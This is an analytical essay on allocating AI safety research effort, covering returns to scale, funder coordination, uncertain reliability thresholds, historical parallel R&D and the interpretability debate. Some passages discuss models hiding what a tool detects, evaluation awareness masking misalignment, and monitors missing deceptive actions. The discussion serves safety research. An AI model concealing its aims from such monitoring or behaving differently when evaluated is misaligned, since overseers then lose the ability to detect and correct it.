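Some evidence on research groups supports the critic's expectation that returns increase at first. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, model academic groups in which interactions between members matter more than the members' average ability. In their theory, as *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) summarises it, a group's quality rises in proportion to its size until the group reaches an upper critical mass, and more slowly after that. A group's total strength is its quality multiplied by its size, so strength has increasing returns to size below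 the upper critical mass.

For example, suppose quality is 1 plus 0.1 per member up to 20 members, and stays at 3 in larger groups. One more person adds 2.1 to the strength of a group of 5, 4.1 to a group of 15 and 3.0 to a group of 25. A funder with one post to give would do the most good by giving it to the group of 15. The theory also has a lower critical mass, below which groups are vulnerable. Kenna and Berche conclude that a discipline does better by supporting medium-sized groups than large ones, and that small groups must try to reach critical mass.

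The evidence is not strong enough to set an efficient scale for a safety method. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same theory, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no sign of critical mass, and that some small groups are as good as large ones or better. It also discusses the possibility that quality produces size, because good groups attract more people and resources. The evidence is also about research groups rather than methods, and ten small groups working on interpretability in different cities might learn from one another almost as well as one large group would.

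Adding people to a line of alignment research may help much less than this theory suggests. One experienced alignment researcher argues that the field's leading thinkers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Newcomers who can lead research usually set off in a new direction, and the researcher had tried several ways of getting leaders to pursue one direction together, none of which worked. Assistants and operational support might still double a leader's speed.

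Some work may also have to happen in sequence. In one simple model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, but 4,000 people would still need 25 years.

If research leaders can't usefully be combined on one line of research, each line has a small efficient scale, and the field should pursue more lines. This need not slow the field down. Suppose that each line takes a random time averaging 30 years, and that its chance of succeeding in the next year stays the same however long people have already worked on it. Ten independent lines then produce their first success after 3 years on average, the same as ten teams on one line whose efforts added up perfectly. But if every line needs 20 years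 of work followed by a random time averaging 10 years, ten lines take 21 years on average and a hundred take 20.1. The important disagreement is therefore about how much of the work has to happen in sequence. The researcher's experience of trying to combine research leaders is weak evidence about that, and about experimental work, where an assistant with a clear task may be much easier to add.

The work of many AI researchers may combine better than the work of many people. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, considers how limits on parallel work could slow technological growth after AI automates research. It points out that automation could speed up research more than adding researchers would, because each AI system may also get better at choosing what to work on. AI systems also presumably won't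 leave a company to start a competitor. By the same reasoning, a developer could assign a thousand copies of a model to one research programme, which would be difficult with a thousand people who each have their own ideas. The copies would still have to finish each step before starting any that depend on it.

### The cost of moving people

The critic's other consideration was comparative advantage, which can cancel most of the benefit of reaching an efficient scale. Suppose twelve researchers each contribute one unit in their own specialty and half a unit anywhere else. If each specialises in a different method, the total benefit is 1.20. If they regroup into four teams of three, each team has one specialist and two people contributing half a unit each, for 2 units in all. The total benefit then rises only to 1.23, which would hardly justify the disruption. If everyone could contribute a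 full unit to any method, the same regrouping would raise it to 2.0.

Expertise can also reduce the gain from spreading people out. If all twelve specialise in the same method, leaving them there gives 0.94, and moving nine into three new teams of three gives only 1.10. The best plan is to keep five in place and move seven to a single second method, which gives 1.31. The loss from switching methods shrinks as people retrain, and it hardly affects students who have not yet chosen a specialty. A funder who wants to change how the field divides its effort may therefore achieve more by training newcomers than by persuading established researchers to move.

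### When several funders share the field

A small funder doesn't have to reach the efficient scale alone, because a method's value depends on the total it receives from all funders. In the running example, the value of one more unit depends on what others have already given.

| Units the method already has | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.140 |
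| 4 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.065 |

Someone with one unit to give does about twice as much good by adding it to a method that already has 1 or 2 units as by starting a new one. A small grant can achieve little when a method is too neglected, even though neglect is a good sign under diminishing returns.

Separate funders can easily leave every method below its efficient scale. Suppose twelve funders have one unit each, and each supports a method that nobody else supports. The total benefit is 1.2. If they instead chose among the twelve methods at random, the total would be 1.63 on average, because some funders would pick the same method by chance. Agreeing on a shortlist of four and choosing at random from it would raise the average to 1.83, compared with 2.0 under full coordination.

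Funders who can see one another's grants may correct some of this on their own. If twelve methods have 1 unit each, a funder who moves a unit to someone else's method loses 0.100 and gains 0.208. But once there are six methods with 2 units each, a funder who moves one unit loses 0.208 and gains only 0.192, so nobody benefits from moving alone and the total stays at 1.85.

Coordination matters much more when methods have to meet a reliability bar. Suppose a method is worth nothing below 3 units of funding and 0.5 at 3 units or more. If twelve funders each put 1 unit into a different method, the total value is zero. A funder who moves to another method only brings it to 2 units, which is still worth nothing. Each funder could reasonably conclude from experience that these methods don't work, even though the same money could have brought four methods up to the bar.

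Funders can avoid this without putting one person in charge of all the money. They can pledge money on condition that others bring the total to 3 units, and take it back if the total falls short. Or three of them can hold a donor lottery, in which each puts in one unit and the winner decides where all 3 go. With the original curve, each funder exchanges a certain benefit of 0.10 for a one-in-three chance of 0.50, which averages 0.17. Only the winner has to study the options. A funder who dislikes variance might refuse, but one who cares only about the expected benefit should accept.

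A large funder with at least 3 units can bring a new method to its efficient scale alone, which changes the best choice for the other funders. Once the method has 3 units, another unit from a small funder adds 0.140, compared with 0.100 if that unit starts another new method. Small funders acting separately would therefore be right to follow the large one for a while, even though three of them could do more good by starting another method together.

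## Allocating effort when nobody knows where the bar is

With a new safety method, people may not know even to within a factor of ten how much work it needs before anyone can rely on it. Suppose a method achieves nothing until the effort behind it reaches a bar *D*, and works fully from then on. The chance that effort *x* is enough is the chance that the bar lies at or below *x*:

P(success with effort x) = P(D ≤ x)

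If the bar is equally likely to lie at 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, spending those amounts gives a 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of success. The actual return is still a single jump, but the funder doesn't know where it will come, so the expected return rises steadily. With many possible locations, the expected return becomes a smooth curve.

The slope of that curve at *x* is the probability density of the bar, or how likely the next small amount of effort is to reach it. Expected returns increase only where this density is rising, so anyone who argues for increasing returns from a reliability bar has to believe that the next unit of effort is more likely to reach the bar than the last one was.

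How long that stays true depends on how much the funder knows. In the table, the funder's best guess is 50 units, and the bar has about a two-in-three chance of lying within the stated factor of that guess. (The uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

| Bar probably within a factor of | Returns increase up to | Chance of success at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42 units | 34% |
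| 2 | 31 units | 24% |
| 3 | 15 units | 14% |
| 10 | 0.25 units | 1% |

If a funder knows the bar to within a factor of 1.5, the expected returns to effort stay close to the original step. With uncertainty of a factor of ten, they diminish almost from the start, even though the method is still worthless below its bar.

### Twenty units and two methods

Suppose the funder now has 20 units of effort and two methods, either of which would be enough if it cleared its bar. The two bars are independent. Under a log-uniform belief, every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the bar, so a bar between 1 and 100 is as likely to be below 10 as above it.

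| Belief about each bar | 20 units on one method | 10 units on each |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 1 to 100 | 65% | 75% |
| Log-uniform from 10 to 1,000 | 15% | 0% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 20% | 19% |

In the first row, 10 units of effort give a method a 50 percent chance of success. Another 10 units on the same method add only 15 percentage points. Spending those units on the second method instead adds 25 points to the chance that at least one method works, because the second succeeds in half of the cases where the first fails.

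The second row has the same shape, but 10 units only bring a method to the bottom of the range. All of the 15 percent comes from the second 10 units, so splitting the money wastes it. The two rows differ in the size of the budget relative to the lowest plausible bar, which is 20 times in the first row and twice in the second. With this kind of belief, an even split is better once the budget passes about 4.7 times the lowest plausible bar, and stays better until the budget covers about 85 percent of the range. Under the first row's belief, a funder with six independent methods would do better still by giving each 3.3 units, for an 84 percent chance that at least one works.

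In the third row, each unit spent on a single method adds one percentage point to the chance of success. Moving 10 units to the second method gives it a 10 percent chance too, but the first method also succeeds in one tenth of the cases where the second does, so the second adds only 9 points.

When success with either method is enough, the funder should look at the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds given that all earlier units have failed. The funder should spread effort across the methods if this chance falls as effort grows, and concentrate on one if it rises. Under the uniform belief, the chance rises slowly, from 1 percent for the first unit to 1.25 percent after 20 failures. Under the first log-uniform belief, it falls from about 10 percent after 2 units to 4 percent after 10 and 2.7 percent after 37. It then rises because the funder is running out of places where the bar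 could be.

The 75 percent chance from splitting also assumes that the bars are independent. If both methods depend on the same missing insight and so share a single bar, splitting gives only a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 65 percent for concentrating. The two plans are equally good if the funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a shared bar. Doubt about whether a method can work at all favors splitting. If each method independently has a 50 percent chance of being unworkable at any level of funding, concentrating gives a 33 percent chance of success and splitting gives 44 percent.

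### Logarithmic returns and the logistic success curve

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for something like the first row in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He considers problems that people need to solve only once and that resemble nothing they have solved before, such as building an economical fusion reactor. If someone doesn't know the difficulty even to an order of magnitude, their belief should be fairly flat on a logarithmic scale. Where it is flat between a lowest plausible difficulty *a* and a highest *b*, the chance of success by effort *x* is

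log(x/a) / log(b/a)

Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount, whether from 2 units to 4 or from 20 to 40, so each additional unit adds less than the one before.

Cotton-Barratt is describing more uncertainty than the table reflects. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the bar. In the table's first two rows, one tenfold range has a 50 percent chance. A log-uniform distribution passes his test only if its upper end is at least about 2,150 times its lower end. If it runs from 1 to 2,150, putting 20 units into one method gives a 39 percent chance of reaching the bar, while splitting them equally between two methods gives a 51 percent chance that at least one reaches its bar.

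He also describes two situations in which the approximation fails. In the first, the problem includes a large, predictable part that someone has to finish whatever happens. If each method in the first row needs 10 more units of such groundwork, concentrating gives a 50 percent chance of success and splitting gives none. In the second, there is a slow route that is sure to work. If it takes 20 units, a funder who concentrates is certain to succeed, and one who splits has a 75 percent chance at most. Some safety work includes a large, predictable part, as in the first situation. For example, a developer who must show that failures are rarer than 10 in a million knows in advance that this takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, however uncertain the rest of the work is.

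Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields of research. If a field contains many problems whose difficulty is spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, then each doubling of resources produces a similar amount of value. One piece of evidence he gives is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States grew roughly linearly with time while spending grew exponentially. He expects returns in a new field to be higher than logarithmic at first, and cites a study that found a square-root relationship in young fields, which still means diminishing returns.

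The field-wide argument adds up the benefits of separate solutions, so it doesn't cover methods that must all work. Suppose success requires three methods, each with a bar drawn independently from a log-uniform distribution between 1 and 100 units, and the funder divides the money equally. The chance that all three work is the cube of the chance that one does. Returns to total funding increase until each method has 7.4 units, or 22 in total, at which point the chance of success is 8 percent. Uncertainty about the bars still leaves a substantial range of increasing returns when all three methods must work, although it removed nearly all the increasing returns to a single method.

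On the logistic success curve from Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue, a project far from success gains almost nothing from a modest improvement. This seems to contradict Cotton-Barratt, but the two positions make different assumptions about the bar. If the odds start at the dialogue's 1,000,000 to 1 against and each unit of effort improves them fivefold, they become even after 8.6 units. The same curve describes a bar with a 90 percent chance of lying between 6.8 and 10.4 units. A funder who accepts these numbers therefore thinks the bar is far away and also claims to know fairly precisely how far.

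In its own example, the dialogue gives reasons for such confidence. The fictional expert says that a company building a novel system needs experienced security professionals in powerful positions to make it secure, and that an adviser with little authority isn't enough. The expert also says the company should expect to take at least 50 percent longer or two extra years, whichever is less. These requirements set a minimum of the kind Cotton-Barratt lists as an exception, so both positions lead to the same advice for that company.

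Increasing returns on Yudkowsky's curve also depend on each fivefold improvement taking about the same amount of additional effort. If multiplying the odds by five instead takes five times as much total effort, each unit of effort adds one in a million to the chance, so 5 units give five in a million and 25 give twenty-five in a million.

Uncertainty about the starting odds makes the two positions more alike. Suppose a funder thinks the odds against success could be anything from 1,000,000 to 1 down to even, with every tenfold range equally likely. The first fivefold improvement adds 8 percentage points on average, and the second adds 11. If the funder knew the odds were 1,000,000 to 1, the second improvement would add five times as much as the first, though both gains would be negligible. For most safety methods, people don't have the evidence to place the bar as precisely as the logistic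 curve requires. Cotton-Barratt's assumption is therefore the better default, and anyone who departs from it should be able to identify the floor.

### What a small trial can reveal

A funder can also try to find out which bar is lower before committing most of the money. In the next table, the funder spends 1 unit on a trial of each method and then puts the remaining 18 units into one of them.

| Belief about each bar | Better plan without a trial | Trial reveals which bar is lower | Trial reveals nothing |
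|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 1 to 100 | 75% | 87% | 64% |
| Log-uniform from 10 to 1,000 | 15% | 26% | 14% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 20% | 34% | 20% |

An informative trial helps in every row. An uninformative one does little harm by itself, but in the first row a funder who concentrates on one method because of it does 11 points worse than with an even split. If the trial sometimes points to the wrong method, and its error rate is the same however far apart the bars are, it has to be right 74 percent of the time in the first row before following it beats an even split. In the second row, 55 percent is enough, because the funder would back a single method anyway, so almost any hint about which to choose is useful.

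Trials can reveal something only if progress is visible below the bar, which depends on what people measure. In the deploy-or-hold example, a test of a model's alignment was worth nothing to the developer until it was right 69 percent of the time, but researchers could still see its accuracy rise from 55 to 65 percent by trying it on models whose alignment they already knew. If they recorded only whether the test had changed a release decision, they would see no progress. Null results from interpretability experiments can be ambiguous for the same reason.

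Visible progress can also mislead. According to the Global Priorities Project essay, when researchers break a question into parts, one part may account for essentially all of the difficulty. A method that has solved nine of its ten sub-problems may be no closer to its bar than one that has solved none. Before relying on a trial, a funder should ask whether it tests the part most likely to fail.

If funders can observe only whether a project has succeeded, running projects in stages can't raise the chance of success on a fixed budget, but it saves money because they can stop at the first success. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes projects that each have a 5 percent chance of success. The cheapest schedule for reaching a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods,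 stopping once a project succeeds.

### Nelson's prototypes

The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In an example from his 1961 paper, which Scherer retells, the Air Force wants a new fighter and can build prototypes of several designs at once. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which the design turns out to be either easy or hard to finish. There is a 40 percent chance that it is easy and takes another $50 million and 20 months; otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes an easy design if it has one. In the last column, each month of delay costs $1 million.

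| Prototypes | Development cost | Time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |

A second prototype pays for itself even if time doesn't matter, because it makes finding an easy design more likely. A third is worthwhile only because it saves time. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force tests up to three in turn and stops at the first easy one, the expected cost falls to $80 million but the time rises to 66 months. Including the cost of delay, the total is $146 million. Testing in turn is the better plan only when a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

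All of this depends on the prototype revealing what kind of design it is. If it revealed nothing, a second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the second prototype is worth building only if the test identifies the kind of design correctly at least 76 percent of the time.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier version of the analysis, recommends parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Another summary of Nelson's memorandum adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially, which may be a demanding condition. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, examined 21 real projects and found that a fairly slow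 rate of learning best explained managers' choices and the outcomes. If people learn slowly, they have to run parallel projects longer, at greater cost, before they can tell which to keep.

### How rival processes became stages of one

Nelson's main example in 1959 was the Manhattan Project, which Lenfle (2011) examines in detail in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. In May 1942 the project's leaders were considering five ways to produce material for an atomic bomb. James Conant, one of the officials in charge, warned that if they dropped some of the five, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

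The leaders of the Manhattan Project didn't know where the bar was either. In October the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for each bomb, and they said to within a factor of ten. An estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. In July 1943 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimates, according to a history by the US Department of Energy (2010).

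One possible material was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium. The project cancelled the centrifuge method of concentrating it in November 1942 and took two other methods to full scale without pilot plants. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, used magnets to bend the paths of lighter atoms more than those of heavier ones. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, forced a uranium gas through a porous barrier that lighter molecules cross more easily.

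Both Y-12 and K-25 ran into serious trouble. Magnet coils at Y-12 shorted out, and by the end of February 1944 its second production unit had made only about 200 grams of material, at 12 percent uranium-235. Nobody could make a good enough barrier for K-25. The managers had already lowered K-25's target in late summer 1943, from full enrichment to about 50 percent, and decided to use its product as feed for Y-12. In 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding a third process, thermal diffusion, only for a slight enrichment at the start. The project's leaders had passed over thermal diffusion in 1942 because they thought it would take too long.

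By spring 1945 the three plants were enriching uranium in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, the thermal diffusion plant raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9 percent. K-25 raised it to 1.1 percent, then 7, then 23 as more of the plant came into use, and Y-12 raised it to as much as 90 percent. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* concludes that all three plants were needed to produce enough enriched uranium for the war's only uranium bomb.

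A process that stopped at 0.9 percent was a failure as a rival to the others, but it was useful as a first stage. Feed at 0.9 percent contains a quarter more uranium-235 than natural uranium, so the next plant could extract roughly a quarter more from the same quantity. The managers had intended the methods as backups for each other, but the methods came to depend on each other. Lenfle dates this change to a crisis in mid-1944 and describes the earlier period as a race between competing methods, but the decision to make K-25 a feeder suggests that the change began about a year earlier.

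Two features of enrichment made the combination possible. The processes all produced the same substance at different concentrations, so one plant could use another's output, as Lenfle points out, and engineers could measure a partial success. The bomb designs had no such common product. When measurements of plutonium, the project's other bomb material, showed in 1944 that it would not work in the planned gun-type bomb, the laboratory couldn't use the partly developed gun as an input to another design. The plutonium work survived because a small group had been studying a different design, implosion, as a backup. Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory's resources to implosion within two weeks, but arranged to be able to restart the abandoned work within a month in case the measurements were wrong.

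Thermal diffusion was similarly available in 1944 because the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, outside the project. He was building a plant with 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring one with 2,142 into operation. Abelson's small effort never came near producing bomb material by itself, but it kept the method available for when the project needed it.

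The project could afford all this because it had about $2.2 billion and Groves considered time more valuable than money. A funder who could pay for only one plant would have had to pick a method early, with little evidence. Scherer notes that the five methods changed rank in perceived promise several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the favourites, and eleven months later the project cancelled it.

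## The dispute over partial and complete interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a partial understanding of an AI model is useful. Some think it already helps with concrete safety problems, and that researchers should judge their tools by how well they work on those problems. Others expect most of the benefit to come only when people understand a model deeply and almost completely. If they are right, short-term tests undervalue the work because they measure it while further progress still adds little benefit.

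The dispute is mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the mechanisms inside it. Participants rarely state the shape of the returns they expect, so readers usually have to infer it from their recommendations.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into labelled features. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the original activations from a small number of features. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it didn't know how to interpret this measure. A lower error was presumably better, but nobody could say how low it had to be, or what a tool with that error could do. The team could see that its work was making the tools more accurate, but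 couldn't tell whether this made them more useful.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers to recognise these requests from a model's activations, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. An ordinary probe that used no autoencoder was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier restricted to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its datasets, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) got similar results on that kind of task with simpler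 methods.

The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. It had reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The team was in effect assuming that the returns curve has no long flat stretch at the start. A method that becomes useful only above a certain level of reliability could fail every such test and still become valuable later. Smith and colleagues partly allow for this when they say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They also say the best justification for the field's large investment was the hope that autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability. That sounds like a bet on increasing returns, although they don't describe it in those terms.

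They were persuaded by negative results from several groups on different tasks, rather than by any single result, because they thought a big step forward shouldn't be so hard to demonstrate. They still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations, such as investigating mysterious failures, but not to change interpretability as a whole.

A few failures are stronger evidence against a tool when success in one area makes success in others more likely. Suppose a tool has a 20 percent chance of being useful in each of ten areas. If the areas are independent, failures in three of them leave the chance in each of the other seven at 20 percent. If instead the tool is useful in all ten or in none, and a useful tool passes 70 percent of its trials, three failures cut the chance to 0.7 percent. But suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that a tool that will eventually be useful is still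 below the threshold and would fail every trial today. Three failures then lower the chance that it will eventually be useful only to 11 percent. The results on autoencoders are strong evidence against a tool that was supposed to be useful already, but much weaker evidence against an unfinished one.

### The pragmatic vision

The team now recommends that researchers pick a concrete task on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by Google DeepMind's account raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0 to roughly 8 percent. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

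The post makes this claim about one case, but it also suggests why returns might diminish in general. The team thinks neural networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics. If researchers find the legible structure first, later work explains less and less.

Diminishing returns are more plausible for finding problems than for ruling them out. Anthropic needed only one good vector to learn that a clean result was misleading. To conclude that a model has no hidden aims, however, a developer may also have to understand the parts of the model that are hard to interpret.

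The pragmatic vision doesn't call for an end to ambitious work. It describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and argues only that the next researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and that its own advice could sacrifice some of them. It recommends limiting an exploratory project to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a concrete task on which the findings help. If a method needs a year of work to reach its bar, a two-week project will say almost nothing about it. (Researchers may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress.)

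A critic complained in the comments that much of AI safety had settled for marginal improvements. A defender replied that most progress happens that way, and that many things help anyone in the middle of the logistic success curve. The critic's objection was that work without a principled basis can easily do harm, so it might be worth nothing even on average. This is different from claiming that small improvements achieve nothing until somebody understands intelligence completely. The two disagree about whether such work improves the odds of success at all, which matters more than whether its returns increase or diminish.

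### The ambitious vision

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends trying to understand neural networks fully. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing messages, which gives a programmer a few confusing clues at a time. With a proper debugger, the programmer sees many false assumptions "all at once". Gao also argues that developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from current models.

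The debugger comparison suggests a jump in value, and Gao calls the work a big bet with a big payoff. It is fair to infer increasing returns from this, but Gao doesn't say that partial understanding is worthless or how much would be enough. Partial understanding can be enough when using a debugger, since a programmer can fix a fault without understanding the whole program.

Gao describes a second way returns could increase. Researchers who fully understood GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would learn a great deal about how to understand its larger successor. Each success would make the next one easier. This claim is about how effort produces understanding, while the debugger comparison is about how understanding produces value, so either could be true without the other.

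Gao's evidence of progress concerns circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), or more than 1,500 separate channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because the team trained new models that were easier to interpret instead of explaining existing ones.

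Both sides want feedback, but they measure different things. Gao wants to replace parts of a model with researchers' explanations of them and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of this test, so researchers use weaker ones to see any progress. The weaker tests would address the worry that progress below a threshold goes unseen, but they don't answer Google DeepMind's question of how high a technique must score before someone can do something useful with it.

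One commenter doubted that complete interpretability is possible, because models absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little reason to call the result ambitious rather than pragmatic.

Another commenter accepted both curves but thought they had different ceilings. When developers optimise a model against the signal from a simple tool, they encourage it to hide whatever the tool detects, which limits how useful the tool can be. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause of a problem. Suppose each unit of pragmatic work closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 40 points, while ambitious work yields the square of the units spent, up to 100 points at ten units. With five units, pragmatic work yields about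 39 points and ambitious work 25. With ten, they yield about 40 and 100. People who agree on both curves can still disagree about what to fund if they expect different amounts of research to be done before it is needed. This commenter had in mind ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

### Whether interpretability can be reliable enough

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards, but rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). It is very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because an investigator may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model would be enough. Nanda suggests a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability,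 and doubts that either interpretability or behavioural methods will meet it for superintelligent AI without a breakthrough.

Nanda accepts that there may be a threshold, but thinks people should plan as if they won't reach it. Flawed methods are still worth combining, because interpretability tools may make different mistakes from behavioural tests. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 deceptive actions and an interpretability tool catches 5 of those 10. The tool is useful immediately, without reaching any threshold, unless the decision requires no more than one miss in a thousand. The idea that returns increase gradually is an inference from this advice, and it applies to the range Nanda considers reachable.

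A commenter suggested a benefit that would require nearly complete understanding of a model. Someone who understood 99.9 percent of it could run just that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda added that even parts that make sense individually might combine into something dangerous.

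Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more explicit about the curve, but seems to describe both gradual returns and a threshold. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that every advance improves people's ability to diagnose models. But the essay's goal is something like an MRI scan for AI, reliable enough to find a wide range of problems in even very advanced models. Amodei expected this within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic was aiming to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also argued that a lead of a year or two over China could decide whether such a scan "essentially works" when powerful AI arrives.

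These positions are compatible if diagnostic ability grows steadily but some decisions require a minimum level of it. Each improvement helps a developer who is looking for faults to fix, but one who wants to use a clean scan to justify a release may gain nothing until the scan is good enough. In 2025 that level looked distant. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, about 3 percent of the billion concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain.

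### What the 2026 findings on neurons change

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable, with many appearing to respond to unrelated things such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. For example, the neuron that responds to cats and cars also responds to foxes' faces, and seems to detect a pointed, V-shaped outline.

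Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. Based on a sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that, by that count, about 90 percent have one main job, 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

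Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent isn't a direct comparison, because the two figures come from different models. Even within GPT-2 XL, finding that a neuron has one main meaning doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and didn't think the work significantly changed the big picture. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) offers some separate support. It found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, so a neuron with two meanings might still be readable in context.

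Nanda's other objection is that a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for something else. To see how this affects the shape of returns, suppose a harmful mechanism uses ten neurons, and people can read each one with the same independent probability. The table shows their chance of recognising the mechanism, depending on how many of its neurons they need to read.

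| Share of neurons people can read | One of the ten is enough | All ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 16% | almost 0 |
| 70% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 74% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

If reading one of the mechanism's ten neurons is enough to identify it, returns diminish, and most of the benefit has arrived by the time investigators can read 70 percent of neurons. If they need to read all ten, most of the benefit comes after 90 percent. The developer with a 10 percent prior needed an audit that catches more than 55 percent of misaligned models before a clean result could justify release. When all ten neurons are needed, investigators must be able to read about 94 percent of neurons to meet that requirement. The developer doesn't meet it by counting only neurons with one main job, but does by also counting those with two related jobs, which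 makes the audit worth 0.37. For a mechanism of 100 neurons, the requirement rises to 99.4 percent. The neuron findings therefore can't show that anyone has met the requirement, because nobody knows how many neurons a dangerous mechanism would use or how many of them an investigator would have to read.

There is a better case that they make it easier to reach. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Cammarata making a claim of this kind, that interpretability may be "far more tractable, possibly in the near term". If neurons are readable as they are, researchers may not need to train an expensive tool to translate them, and can spend more effort on how neurons work together.

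A lower cost could also change how to divide the effort. In the earlier example of a funder with 20 units and two independent methods, concentrating the money was better when each method's threshold lay between 10 and 1,000 units, but splitting it was better when each threshold lay between 1 and 100. If the new findings reduced the cost of full understanding by a similar factor, they would support spending more on ambitious interpretability overall but weaken the case for concentrating that money on a single approach.

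In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad review published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and leave the question open. They count the pragmatic and ambitious visions among six orientations in the field. They say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

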